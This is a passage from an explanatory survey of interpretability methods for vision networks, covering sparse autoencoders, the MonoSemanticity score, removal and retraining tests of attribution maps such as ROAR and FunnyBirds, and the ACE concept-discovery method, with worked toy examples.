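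### More concepts than units

A leading explanation for why a network would put snow and dogs in the same unit is superposition, in which a layer represents more concepts than it has units. In an invented layer with two units, wheels produce activations in the direction $(1, 0)$, roofs in the direction $(0, 1)$ and racetracks in the direction $(0.6, 0.8)$. The first unit responds to wheels and racetracks, and the second to roofs and racetracks, so neither can be named after a single concept. But each concept still has its own direction, and later layers can usually distinguish the concepts as long as few of them occur in the same image.

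A sparse autoencoder tries to find such directions without any labels. It is a small separate network, trained on the activations $z$ of one layer of the network under study. Jacquier, Vakalopoulou and Hosseini (2026), in *Beyond the Hard Budget*, describe the now standard version, called Top-k. Its encoder turns the activations into a much longer list of feature activations $a$, and its decoder tries to rebuild the original activations from that list:

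$$a = \mathrm{TopK}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(W_e(z - b) + b_e)\big), \qquad \hat z = W_d\,a + b$$

The matrices $W_e$ and $W_d$ and the constants $b$ and $b_e$ are learned. TopK keeps the $k$ largest values and sets the rest to zero, which makes the list sparse. Each column of $W_d$ is the direction of one feature. Training minimises the reconstruction error $\|z - \hat z\|^2$ over many images. Jacquier and colleagues used 8,192 features, of which 32, 64 or 128 could be active at once.

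Suppose the invented layer produces $z = (3, 4)$, and the autoencoder has already learned the three directions. With all constants at zero, the encoder multiplies $z$ by each direction and gets 3 for wheels, 4 for roofs and $0.6 \times 3 + 0.8 \times 4 = 5$ for racetracks. With $k = 1$, it keeps only the racetrack feature, and the decoder returns $5 \times (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4)$, a perfect reconstruction. Adding 3 times the wheel direction to 4 times the roof direction would also give $(3, 4)$, but that takes two features and $k = 1$ allows only one. If the photograph showed a wheel and a roof but no racetrack, the autoencoder would have chosen the wrong feature even though its reconstruction error was zero.

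Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026) stress in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* that sparse autoencoders are usually trained only to produce a sparse code and an accurate reconstruction. This training does not reward a feature for having a single meaning. With a fixed number of active features, features that mix concepts can even give the most accurate reconstruction. Researchers therefore have to measure whether the features are monosemantic.

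### The MonoSemanticity score

Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, proposed a measure that needs neither names nor labels. Their MonoSemanticity score is high if the images that activate a feature resemble one another. A second network, the comparison encoder, turns every image into a list of numbers called an embedding, and the resemblance $s_{ij}$ of two images is the cosine similarity of their embeddings. The score is the average resemblance over all pairs of images, with more weight on pairs that both activate the feature strongly:

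$$\mathrm{MS} = \frac{\sum_{i<j} a_i a_j\, s_{ij}}{\sum_{i<j} a_i a_j}$$

Here $a_i$ is the feature's activation on image $i$. Take three images, two of pelicans and one of a racetrack, with invented numbers for two features:

| Pair of images | Resemblance | Weight for feature A | Weight for feature B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pelican 1, pelican 2 | 0.9 | 1.0 × 0.8 = 0.80 | 1.0 × 0.2 = 0.20 |
| Pelican 1, racetrack | 0.1 | 1.0 × 0.2 = 0.20 | 1.0 × 0.8 = 0.80 |
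| Pelican 2, racetrack | 0.2 | 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 | 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 |
| Score | | 0.67 | 0.25 |

Feature A responds mainly to the pelicans and scores 0.67. Feature B responds to one pelican and the racetrack and scores 0.25. A feature equally active on all three images would score 0.4, the plain average of the resemblances, so 0.4 is the baseline for other scores.

The encoder compares whole images, so a feature that stands for one concept can still score poorly. For example, a feature that responded to stripes on zebras, shirts and road crossings would have a single meaning, but the images that activate it would have little else in common.

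*Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* reports that autoencoders trained on models such as CLIP make individual features significantly more monosemantic, and that sparsity and a large number of features matter most. It also includes a benchmark from a large user study to check whether the evaluation agrees with human perception.

*Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) studies models that summarise places on the Earth's surface, and scores their features on satellite images. The raw units scored no higher than a baseline feature that is equally active everywhere. The autoencoder features did better, but so did those of an autoencoder whose decoder stayed frozen during training. Its gain above the baseline was 83% to 87% of the trained version's. Most of the gain therefore apparently comes from sparsity itself rather than from learning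 good directions. This makes sense because a feature that is active only on the few images furthest along some direction will tend to be active on images that are close together, even if the direction has no meaning.

For ImageNet, Jacquier and colleagues report the score together with class purity, a measure based on labels. Class purity is the share of the images activating a feature that belong to the most common class among them.

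| Network | Active features ($k$) | Average MonoSemanticity score | Average class purity |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 32 | 0.498 | 0.220 |
| CLIP | 128 | 0.424 | 0.103 |
| SigLIP2 (similar to CLIP) | 32 | 0.586 | 0.285 |
| SigLIP2 | 128 | 0.560 | 0.188 |
| Transformer trained on class labels | 32 | 0.346 | 0.244 |
| Transformer trained on class labels | 128 | 0.155 | 0.065 |

Both measures fall when more features may be active at once, which is consistent with sparsity being important. A purity of 0.220 is far above chance with 1,000 classes, but many classes share wheels or stripes, so a feature for either should have low purity. Jacquier and colleagues also trained versions with a penalty on the activations that TopK would discard. For CLIP with 32 active features, the score rose from 0.498 to 0.526 and purity from 0.220 to 0.278, while reconstruction barely changed.

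The two measures rank the networks differently. At $k = 32$, the transformer trained on class labels has slightly purer features than CLIP but a much lower MonoSemanticity score.

### The score depends on who compares the images

Filus and Pokuciński (2026), in *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence*, found that the choice of comparison encoder can greatly change the MonoSemanticity score. Some encoders place all images close together. On Mini-ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet with 100 classes, the average cosine similarity between images was 0.52 for CLIP and 0.33 for BLIP2, which both combine images and text, and 0.07 for DINOv3, which learns from images alone. The MonoSemanticity scores followed the same order and were consistently highest with CLIP and lowest with DINOv3.

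Suppose, in the pelican example, that another encoder rates every pair as more alike, so that the resemblances of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.2 become 0.95, 0.55 and 0.6. Feature B, which mixes pelicans and racetracks, now scores 0.63, close to the 0.67 that feature A had before. Feature A rises to 0.83, so it still ranks above feature B, but the score of 0.63 can't be interpreted without knowing that a feature equally active on all three images would get 0.7.

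This also casts doubt on comparisons between different kinds of data. In *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities*, Liao, Yang and Wei (2026) report a score of 0.492 for images and 0.869 for text at one layer of Qwen2.5-VL, a model that takes both. They conclude that single-meaning features are harder to learn for images. A higher baseline similarity between texts could also produce this gap.

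Filus and Pokuciński propose a measure that doesn't use a comparison encoder. They describe each image by the set of autoencoder features active on it. To score a feature, they take pairs of images on which it is active. For each pair, they divide the number of active features both images share by the number active on at least one of them. If features 1, 2 and 3 are active on one image and 2, 3 and 4 on the other, the result is 2/4. The feature's score is the average over many such pairs.

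With DINOv3, the new measure mostly agreed with the MonoSemanticity score, and the correlation across features was above 0.75 for 16 of 18 autoencoders. With CLIP, the correlation ranged from 0.22 to 0.90. The two measures ranked two DINOv3 features in opposite orders. One feature responded to animals, textures, boats and food, and the other to islands and musical instruments. The MonoSemanticity score was around 0.3 for both but higher for the first, whereas the new measure gave the first 0.05 and the second 0.12.

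The new measure is partly circular because the autoencoder being tested also supplies the descriptions of the images. If its features often became active together for no good reason, the images would appear to have a lot in common. As a safeguard, Filus and Pokuciński suggest checking how much the embeddings of a feature's images vary, but this again requires an encoder.

### Autoencoder features against human labels

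In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders with 128 to 4,096 features on embeddings from CLIP and DINOv2, then compared the features with concepts that people had labelled. The concepts were bird attributes from CUB and objects from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. For each concept, the team looked for the feature that was active on the set of images closest to those labelled with the concept, measured by F1.

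They then repeated the measurement on an autoencoder with random weights and on purely random activations. The match with human labels dropped clearly in both cases, but the average MonoSemanticity score changed little. This fits the result for the frozen decoder, and it means a fairly high average is weak evidence that an autoencoder has learned anything. Klotz and colleagues acknowledge that the score was designed for single features, not for averaging over a whole autoencoder.

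A feature can also match a label by responding to something that usually appears with the concept, as some concept detectors do. To test for this, Klotz and colleagues used an image generator to make pairs of pictures that differ in one respect, such as a bird with a plain or spotted breast, or a street with or without a car. They checked the edits with a classifier and then by hand. When an edit changes a plain breast to a spotted one, the features matched to "spotted" should become active and those matched to "plain" should become inactive. Their score adds the net share of pairs in which features become active as expected to the net share in which features become inactive as expected. It fell to nearly zero for the random versions.

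The two tests gave conflicting results for large autoencoders. On CUB, the match between labels and Top-k features improved up to 2,048 features, but the response to edits peaked early and then fell sharply. On COCO, most types of autoencoder responded less well to edits once they had more than about 1,000 features, even though the match with labels kept improving or held steady. Klotz and colleagues had already subtracted the score of an untrained autoencoder of the same size, because lucky matches are more likely with more features. They recommend a moderate number of features. As with Network Dissection, a feature for something nobody labelled doesn't count towards the score.

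### One concept in several pieces

A feature can have a single meaning and still miss most of the concept it seems to represent. Suppose a probe dataset contains 100 photographs of dogs, 20 of them poodles. One feature is active only on the 80 other dogs, and a second only on the poodles. Both would probably get high MonoSemanticity scores, because images on which a feature is inactive don't affect its score. Both also have perfect precision for "dog", but their IoU for "dog" is 0.8 and 0.2. Anyone who calls the first one "the dog feature" will wrongly conclude, when it is inactive on a photograph of a poodle, that the network detected no dog.

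Klotz and colleagues list feature absorption as a failure in which specialised features cover the gaps in a general one. Sparsity encourages this because describing a poodle as "dog" plus "poodle" uses two of the $k$ active features, while a single feature that combines both uses one. Splitting is the more general case, in which several narrow features each cover part of a concept and none covers all of it.

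To measure how much this matters, they let up to three features represent a concept together. The procedure picks the feature that matches the labels best, removes the images it accounts for, and picks the next feature for the rest. The concept counts as present if any of the chosen features is active. These groups matched the human labels better than single features did for every type of autoencoder and on both datasets, so part of the information about a concept was split across features. The groups still matched the labels much less well than a linear classifier trained on the same embeddings with labels.

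The procedure can recombine only some kinds of split concepts. Klotz and colleagues motivate it with a "striped belly" concept that splits into one feature for stripes and one for the belly. An image with a striped belly should activate both features, but a rule that accepts either one would also accept striped wings and plain bellies. The rule suits the poodle example better than this one, so the results may understate how often concepts split.

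Concepts can also be split across several features within a single image. Mencattini and colleagues point out that when researchers train an autoencoder on a transformer's activations for each image patch separately, shuffling the patches would leave the training loss unchanged. The loss therefore does not favour one feature that covers a whole staircase over several that each cover scattered parts of it. In real images, however, neighbouring patches usually show the same thing. In DINOv2, a patch's true neighbours predicted its activations better than random patches from the same image did.

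One autoencoder splits its features into two groups. The first describes what an image patch shares with the patches around it, and the second describes local details such as edges. A penalty favours similar values across neighbouring patches for the first group and different values for the second. On synthetic data with known concepts, this version recovered the concepts better in 96% of comparisons on average.

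They then tested it on DINOv2's activations for ADE20K, where every pixel has a label. For each class, they took the feature that detected it best and divided its F1 by that of a linear classifier trained on the labels. The ordinary Top-k autoencoder reached 57.5% of the classifier's F1, and the new one reached 65.4%. A language model that was not shown which autoencoder each feature came from also rated the new one's features as more consistent in meaning. The new autoencoder's reconstruction was less accurate, mostly in fine detail, which is evidence that reconstruction accuracy can conflict with capturing whole concepts.

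Liao and colleagues found a similar result with a different method. In Qwen2.5-VL, a feature that seemed to stand for a park bench was also active on patches of grass. They grouped patches by position and by how strongly the model's attention linked them, then trained the autoencoder to use the same features throughout a group and different ones in different groups. At one layer, the average IoU between a coherent region and its best-matching feature rose from 0.516 to 0.594. Even after this training, the best feature typically missed a large part of its region or was active well outside it.

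## Whether removing the highlighted parts changes the decision

Autoencoder features and named units describe what a network contains, whereas an attribution map is about a single decision. If the network relied on a highlighted region, deleting that region should lower the class score. Researchers have built many tests on this idea, which also applies to internal units and concepts. For attribution maps, these tests are mainly relevant to feature isolation.

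### Following the score as parts disappear

The basic removal test consists of removing pixels or patches in order of their supposed importance and measuring the class score as they are removed, as Leino and colleagues did with units and pixels. The score should fall quickly if the order is right.

In the invented network for sports cars, the wheels in the racetrack photograph add 5 points to the "sports car" logit, the bodywork adds 4, the roof adds 3 and the track adds nothing. Suppose that deleting a part subtracts exactly its points from the logit. Map A ranks the parts as wheels, bodywork, roof, track, and map B ranks them as roof, wheels, track, bodywork.

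| Parts deleted | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Area under the curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit with map A's order | 12 | 7 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 4.00 |
| Logit with map B's order | 12 | 9 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 5.75 |

The area is the average height of the line through the five points, and a smaller area is better. Random orders have an average area of 6, so map B is barely better than chance.

The insertion test starts from an image without any of the parts and restores them in order of importance, so a larger area is better. Map A scores 8 and map B scores 6.25. In this network, a map's deletion and insertion areas always add up to 12, so the two tests always rank maps the same way. The rankings can differ in a real network, where the effect of one part depends on which others are present.

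Both tests use only the order of the parts, so a map that gave the wheels 99% of the credit would get the same result as map A if the order were the same. A good result is also weak evidence of class distinction, since map A does better because the wheels are deleted first, and the wheels count just as much toward "convertible".

Removed pixels have to be replaced with something. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) describe the main versions of this test in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*. Samek and colleagues (2017) divided images into 9-by-9-pixel squares, filled the highest-ranked squares with random values and averaged the drop in the score over all steps. Petsiuk and colleagues (2018) set pixels to zero for deletion, and for insertion restored them onto a blurred copy of the image.

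### A damaged image is an unfamiliar one

The main objection to removal tests is that a network may misclassify a damaged image only because the image is unlike those it was trained on. This objection led Singla and Feizi to use noise instead of black patches.

In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a randomly chosen 90% of the pixels in ImageNet pictures with the average colour. A ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.68% on intact pictures to 0.5% on the damaged ones. New networks trained from scratch on pictures damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the information needed to recognise the classes was still there, but the original network couldn't use it in that form.

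Removing the highlighted parts can bias a comparison between maps as well as add noise to it. Depending on the map, the removal leaves scattered specks or one large hole, and a map could score better because the damage confuses the network more.

### Retraining on the damaged images

Hooker and colleagues proposed a remedy called ROAR ("remove and retrain"). For each explanation method, they computed a map for every training and test image and replaced the top-ranked 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of pixels with the average colour. They then trained new ResNet-50 networks from random weights on the damaged training images and measured accuracy on the damaged test images. Better explanation methods should lead to lower accuracy.

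The experiments covered 18 variants of explanation methods on ImageNet, Food 101 (dishes) and Birdsnap (bird species), with five training runs for each condition. Two rankings that ignore the network served as controls, one random and one from an edge-detection filter.

The plain gradient, guided backpropagation and Integrated Gradients all did worse than random on all three datasets and at every level of removal. SmoothGrad, which averages the maps from 15 noisy copies of the image, was no better than random. SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares these maps before averaging them, and VarGrad, which takes their variance, both did far better than random. Without retraining, the three basic methods had all seemed to work, because accuracy fell steeply whichever pixels were removed.

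These results were alarming for users of the standard methods, but it is less clear what they show about the explanations, because ROAR never tests the network that the maps explain. Suppose a network recognises drakes only by the water, and a map correctly highlights the water. With the water removed, the retrained network can learn to use the bird instead, so accuracy stays high and the correct map gets a bad score. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that they evaluate a different network, and that accuracy may not fall until all redundant copies of some information are removed. They still consider a drop in accuracy good evidence that the removed pixels were informative to the original network.

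Hooker and colleagues tested ROAR on artificial data. They generated 16 numbers per example, of which only the first four carried information about the label, and added shared noise to all 16. Without retraining, a linear model got worse quickly when they removed the 12 uninformative numbers first. With retraining, it didn't get worse until those 12 were gone. Hooker and colleagues count this in favour of ROAR, since removing uninformative numbers shouldn't matter. But the best linear model gives those 12 numbers some weight, because they help it estimate the shared noise and subtract it. The original model therefore relied on them even though they carried no information about the label, and a faithful explanation would have to include them.

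The shape of the holes can also reveal the class. If a map highlights a bird and ROAR removes the highlighted pixels, the hole has the outline of a bird, and a retrained network can learn to recognize the bird from that outline. Rong and colleagues identified this leak in 2022. Randomly scattered holes have no such outline, which may partly explain why several methods did worse than random removal.

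Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found that ROAR also gives better scores to blurry maps. Blurring a finished map can't add information about the network, because the blur filter doesn't use the network. Yet blurring lowered the retrained accuracy, which counts as an improvement, in 76 of 81 comparisons across three small datasets. It also improved the score in 78 of 81 comparisons on ROAD, a version of the test that Rong and colleagues designed to reduce such distortions.

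This is probably because blurry maps remove compact regions, while sharp maps remove scattered pixels whose neighbours hold nearly the same information. When Song and colleagues randomly removed half of each picture in CUB, accuracy was 71% with scattered pixels removed and 28% with one solid rectangle removed. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* notes that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad seemed to remove whole objects, while the other methods removed pixels spread over the image. Some of these two methods' lead may therefore come from the shape of the removed areas, and random rectangles would have been a tougher control than random pixels.

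Song and colleagues also constructed an extreme case with two-pixel images, where the first pixel alone determines the label. Some networks rely on the first pixel and others on the second. A faithful explanation highlights whichever pixel the network uses. An explanation that always highlights the first pixel contains no information about the network, but it gets the better ROAR score because removing that pixel always removes the information that determines the label.

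ROAR also takes a lot of computation. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) compared eight methods at five levels of removal with three training runs each, or 120 trained networks in all, and had to use the small images of CIFAR-10 instead of ImageNet. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) also fell back on CIFAR-10. In that test, accuracy did not drop until 70% of the pixels had been removed in the order given by Integrated Gradients. Grad-CAM did slightly better than InputIBA, but not after InputIBA's maps were smoothed, which fits the later finding about blur.

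### Preparing the network for a missing patch

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024), in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, found a way to prepare a network for damaged images with less computation. They divide each ImageNet picture into a grid of 16 patches and delete only one patch at a time. Before the test, they train the existing network for another 30 epochs (passes through the training data), with one random patch blanked out in half of the images, so that training and testing use the same mixture of intact and damaged images. They can use the same prepared network for all explanation methods, and the holes can't reveal the class because their position doesn't depend on what the image shows.

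For each image, the test records how much the logit drops when each patch disappears, and adds up the map's credit within each patch. The in-domain single-deletion score is the average agreement between the two over $N$ images:

$$\mathrm{IDSDS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} r\big(\text{credit per patch},\ \text{drop in logit per patch}\big)$$

Here $r$ is Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if both lists put the patches in the same order, −1 if the orders are opposite and around 0 if they are unrelated. On the sports car, the correlation with the true contributions is 1 for map A and 0 for map B.

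The extra training hardly changed ResNet-50's accuracy on intact images, which went from 76.1% to 76.9%. When Hesse and colleagues deleted whichever patch did the most harm, accuracy fell to 41.9% before the extra training and to 54.0% after it, so the training removed about a third of the original drop. Some of that third was presumably due to the network's unfamiliarity with images that have missing patches, and some may reflect a network that has learned to classify with less of the picture.

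This second possibility matters because the explanation is then for a slightly different network. Hesse and colleagues found that the probability for the correct class differed by 0.049 on average between the original and prepared ResNet-50, compared with 0.133 between ResNet-50 and VGG-16. Grad-CAM maps and the images that most activated individual units were also similar before and after preparation. The prepared network is much closer to the original than any network retrained for ROAR.

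The evaluation covered 23 methods on the whole ImageNet validation set. Among the methods that work on an ordinary ResNet-50, Integrated Gradients came first with 0.255 when its baseline was random colours instead of black. Grad-CAM followed with 0.236. Both scores are well above chance but far from 1. SmoothGrad lowered the score of every method it was combined with, in agreement with ROAR.

Two networks designed to be explainable did better. B-cos, a ResNet-50 whose training aligns its weights with the input, scored 0.314, and BagNet-33 scored 0.797. BagNet's design suits the test almost perfectly because it processes small patches separately and combines the evidence with a linear classifier, so deleting one patch removes little more than that patch's own evidence. The extra training also raised BagNet's accuracy by more than 4 points, so the prepared BagNet may differ from its original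 more than the other networks differ from theirs.

The score depends on the network as well as the method. Maps were less accurate by this measure for deeper and wider ResNets, and less accurate for a vision transformer than for ResNet-50 or VGG-16. Hesse and colleagues see this as evidence of a trade-off between accuracy and explainability. Another possibility is that the more accurate networks rely more on combinations of patches, which a test of single patches can't measure. Maps of the logit scored higher than maps of the softmax probability, which is expected because the test compares every map with drops in the logit.

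Filling the holes with random values or a blurred image instead of zeros gave nearly the same order of methods, with rank correlations of 0.99 and 0.96. Using 64 patches instead of 16 also gave a similar order, but most methods then scored between 0 and 0.06. With 16 patches, the test can't show whether a map separates a wheel from the track beneath it when both fall in the same patch, and feature isolation often requires that separation.

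### Birds with removable parts

A square patch rarely matches what people would call a part. The same team's earlier project, *FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023), avoided this problem by drawing its own images. The team designed 4 beaks, 3 pairs of eyes, 4 kinds of feet, 9 tails and 6 pairs of wings, which allow 2,592 combinations, and picked 50 of these as species. The dataset has 50,000 training images and 500 test images, with random viewpoints, lighting and background objects. A human expert classified 97.4% of the test images correctly.

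To remove a beak, the program draws the same scene again without it, which leaves no hole and shows the body behind the beak correctly. The training set also includes birds with missing parts, labelled with every species that the remaining parts fit, so an image with a part removed resembles images the network was trained on.

Hesse and colleagues translate each explanation into a score for each part, such as the total credit inside its outline, and into a list of the parts that matter. Six protocols then test the explanation:

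- The synthetic data check compares the listed parts with the sets of parts that are enough to identify the species, and uses the set with the best overlap.
- The preservation check deletes all the parts not on the list. The predicted species should stay the same.
- The deletion check deletes the listed parts. The predicted species should change.
- The distractibility test looks for listed parts and background objects whose removal lowers the logit by less than 5%. There should be none.
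- The single-deletion test correlates the part scores with the drop in the logit when each part disappears, and rescales the result so that 0.5 means no correlation and 1 a perfect one.
- The target sensitivity test asks for maps of two other species, each of which shares two different parts with the bird. Each map should give more credit to the parts that its species shares.

The first three protocols measure completeness, and distractibility prevents an explanation from scoring well by listing everything. The single-deletion test measures correctness. Target sensitivity comes closest to measuring class distinction, but it only tests whether a map changes with the class being explained, not whether the map shows what separates two similar species.

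In tests of 24 combinations of networks and methods, BagNet had the best overall score. Integrated Gradients did best on average among the methods that work with any network. Grad-CAM and RISE (which covers random parts of the image and records the output) tended to miss relevant parts, perhaps because their maps are coarse and the parts are small. Every method was weakest on correctness, because the maps usually highlighted the important parts but ranked them poorly. The order of the methods also changed between networks, so a result for ResNet-50 may not hold for a transformer.

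Because the program records where every part is, Hesse and colleagues could check other kinds of explanation too. The ProtoPNet network explains its classification by matching a patch in the new image to a training patch that supposedly looks like it. Out of 1,000 such patches, only 510 touched the same part of the bird in both images, and 26.3% touched no part. Another method explains the difference between two species by swapping patches between two photographs until the prediction changes. The species differed in about four parts, but an average of nearly three swaps per pair did not exchange corresponding parts, for example swapping an eye for a neck. A viewer could learn little from these swaps about what distinguishes the two species.

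In FunnyBirds, only the sets of parts that are enough to identify a species are known in advance, and a trained network may rely on any of these sets. The effect of each part on the network is still measured by removing that part alone, which assumes that the parts act separately. If the beak and the tail are each enough to identify a bird, removing either one may hardly change the logit, in which case both will appear unimportant.

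Replacing natural photographs with synthetic images also removes some of the problems that explanations are supposed to reveal. The backgrounds in FunnyBirds are random, so none is tied to a class as water is to drakes, and a network has no reason to learn a spurious feature. Hesse and colleagues tried real backgrounds and textured parts, but the networks learned to ignore these and the results barely changed. They recommend using FunnyBirds together with tests on natural images. Both are needed because they can rank the same method differently. On ResNet-50, RISE came second of 19 methods in the FunnyBirds single-deletion test but seventh in the ImageNet version.

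### Why the tests rank the same maps differently

*Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* includes scores for the same methods under four removal tests, all with a ResNet-50. These are some of them, and higher is better in every column:

| Method | Many patches deleted in turn | One patch, network unprepared | One patch, network prepared | One part, FunnyBirds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
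| Grad-CAM | 0.537 | 0.342 | 0.236 | 0.555 |
| RISE | 0.480 | 0.192 | 0.131 | 0.576 |
| Integrated Gradients, black baseline | 0.162 | 0.208 | 0.196 | 0.587 |
| Integrated Gradients, random baseline | 0.198 | 0.261 | 0.255 | 0.562 |
| Integrated Gradients, black baseline, absolute values | 0.264 | 0.174 | 0.111 | 0.523 |
| Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad-Squared | 0.395 | 0.168 | 0.075 | 0.519 |

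The columns use different scales, so only the order within each column is meaningful. Preparing the network moves Integrated Gradients with a random baseline ahead of Grad-CAM. Across all methods, though, the two single-patch tests on ImageNet agree fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.89. The objection about unfamiliar images is therefore correct, but accounting for it changes the ranking only moderately when a single patch is missing.

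The number of patches deleted makes a bigger difference. SmoothGrad-Squared more than doubles the score of Integrated Gradients when many patches are deleted, but cuts it by more than half when only one is deleted, with a prepared network. SmoothGrad-Squared also scored far ahead in ROAR, which removes up to 90% of the pixels. Squaring a map discards its signs, so a patch with negative credit, which counts against the class and belongs at the bottom of the ranking, can move to the top.

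Hesse and colleagues suspect that the sign matters most when the damaged image is still close to the one the map was computed from. The usual many-patch test relies on a map of the intact photograph even when most of the photograph is gone. To test their idea, they recomputed the map after every deletion. Signed versions of Integrated Gradients then did better than unsigned ones in the many-patch test as well.

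Shanklin and colleagues explain such disagreements more generally. They rewrite eight measures of faithfulness in a common form:

$$\mathrm{Faith} = \mathcal{A}_{x'}\big[\ell\big(s(x),\, s(x')\big)\big]$$

Here $s(x)$ is the score of the predicted class on the original input and $s(x')$ its score on an altered one. The rule $\ell$ determines which response counts in the explanation's favour, and $\mathcal{A}$ combines the results, usually by averaging. The eight measures differ in these choices:

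| Measure | Change to the input | Good result |
|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | Apply alterations from a chosen distribution | The credits predict each change in score |
| Faithfulness correlation | Replace random sets of features | Sets with more credit cause larger drops |
| Comprehensiveness | Delete the selected features | The score falls |
| Area over the perturbation curve | Randomise top-ranked regions step by step | The score falls quickly |
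| Prediction gap, important features | Add noise to top-ranked features | The score moves in either direction |
| Sufficiency | Delete all but the selected features | The score stays high |
| Insertion area | Restore top-ranked pixels to a blurred image | The score recovers quickly |
| Prediction gap, unimportant features | Add noise to the remaining features | The score hardly moves |

They also construct a case in which a different explanation scores best on each of infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness. The model has four features and a score of 20. Removing only the first, second, third or fourth feature lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 or 1 points, respectively. The three explanations give different credit to each feature, so they differ in which two features they rank highest.

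| Two highest-ranked features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Points lost if only these two remain (lower is better) | Points lost if these two disappear (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

The first explanation has an infidelity of zero because its credits are exactly 12, 3, 2 and 1. But deleting features 3 and 4 together lowers the score by 19 points, while deleting them separately lowers it by only 2 and 1, because either one can largely make up for the loss of the other. A test that removes one feature at a time can't detect this, and neighbouring pixels in a photograph are often redundant in the same way.

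Shanklin and colleagues don't think more data could show which measure is right, because all three columns are exact, with no noise or sampling error, and they still disagree. In their view, the trouble is that a map or a list of features could mean that the prediction depends on these features, that they are enough to produce it, or that the credits predict what each removal will do. People have to decide which meaning applies by considering what the explanation is for.

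Their main example is the notice that US lenders must send when they refuse credit. Suppose a short credit history and high use of existing credit together raise the predicted risk by 4 points, but neither raises it alone. A late payment adds 3 points and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. A method that splits joint effects equally gives 2 points to each of the first two factors, so a two-reason notice lists the late payment and the inquiries. Yet correcting an error in the figure for credit use would lower the predicted risk by 4 points, more than correcting either listed factor. This is an argument against splitting the effect if the notice is meant to help applicants find mistakes.

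The argument is persuasive about what to remove and what to compare, but data can settle part of the dispute over what should replace the removed pixels. The two single-patch tests on ImageNet are meant to measure the same thing, and comparing them shows how much unfamiliar holes distort the ranking. Shanklin and colleagues allow that the choice of replacement can be a question of measurement in some settings and of meaning in others. They leave out ROAR because it changes the model as well as the input.

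In an image of a drake on a pond, deleting the water shows whether the network needs it to recognize the drake, and keeping only the water shows whether the network would classify an empty pond as a drake. A network could pass one test and fail the other, so someone looking for spurious features would want both results.

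## Whether concepts account for the network's output

Researchers can test an explanation made of concepts and importances more directly than by removing concepts. If the concepts account for the decision, it should be possible to calculate the network's logits from them. An early method for finding concepts automatically was presented with removal tests, and the limits of those tests help explain why later researchers tried the calculation.

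### Concepts cut out of photographs

TCAV needs a person to choose each concept and supply examples of it. Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, removed this step with a method called ACE, which looks for a class's concepts in the class's own photographs. They applied it to Inception-V3, a convolutional ImageNet network, with 50 training images per class:

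1. Cut each image into 15, 50 and 80 segments. The small segments tend to contain textures, and the large ones parts or whole objects.
2. Resize each segment to the network's input size, fill the rest with grey, and record the activations in a late layer.
3. Sort the segments into 25 clusters with similar activations, and keep the 40 segments nearest the centre of each cluster.
4. Discard clusters that are very small or come from only a few images. For "police van", asphalt stays because nearly every photograph shows some, while grass from a single photograph goes.
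5. Compute a TCAV score for each remaining cluster, with its segments as the concept images.

For the "basketball" class, the most important concept was the players' jerseys, not the ball. Ghorbani and colleagues then checked 50 training images and found a jersey in 48 of them.

The clusters also made sense to people. Thirty participants tried to pick the odd one out among six image segments, and they were right 99% of the time for ACE's concepts and 97% for concepts that people had labelled by hand. They agreed less when describing a concept in one word, with 56% on average choosing the most common word or a synonym. ACE can also return the same concept several times, as it did with wavy, calm and shiny sea.

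To test the importance of concepts, Ghorbani and colleagues took 1,000 validation images from 100 classes and matched each image segment to its nearest concept. Removing the five most important concepts made the network misclassify more than 80% of the images it had classified correctly. With only those five concepts in the images, the network reached about 80% of its original accuracy.

They also made 100 images per class by placing segments from the class's four most important concepts at random on a blank background. The network classified more than 80% of these images correctly for 20 classes, and over 40% for more than half of the classes. Chance accuracy is 0.1%. The network can apparently recognize a zebra from scattered patches of its skin, without seeing a head or four legs.

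The stitched images are good evidence that the segments can be enough for a classification, but they don't show that the network relies on them in an ordinary photograph, where it may have other evidence. Some of the segments also contain most of the object, so removing the "lionfish" concept may remove most of the fish. Ghorbani and colleagues compared their ordering with random and reversed ones, but a control that removed equally large areas would have been stricter.

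A more basic limit is that both tests feed pixels back into the network. A segment labelled "jersey" also contains skin, folds and the outline of a shoulder, and the network can use all of these. The tests also use only the order of the importance scores, so replacing scores of 0.9 and 0.8 with 0.9 and 0.1 would not change the results.

### Predicting the logits from the explanation

*Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (Kumar and Ahuja, 2025) argues that researchers have overestimated how faithful such explanations are. It studies methods that, like ACE, discover concepts without labels. Each method came with its own measure of faithfulness, and nobody had compared the measures.

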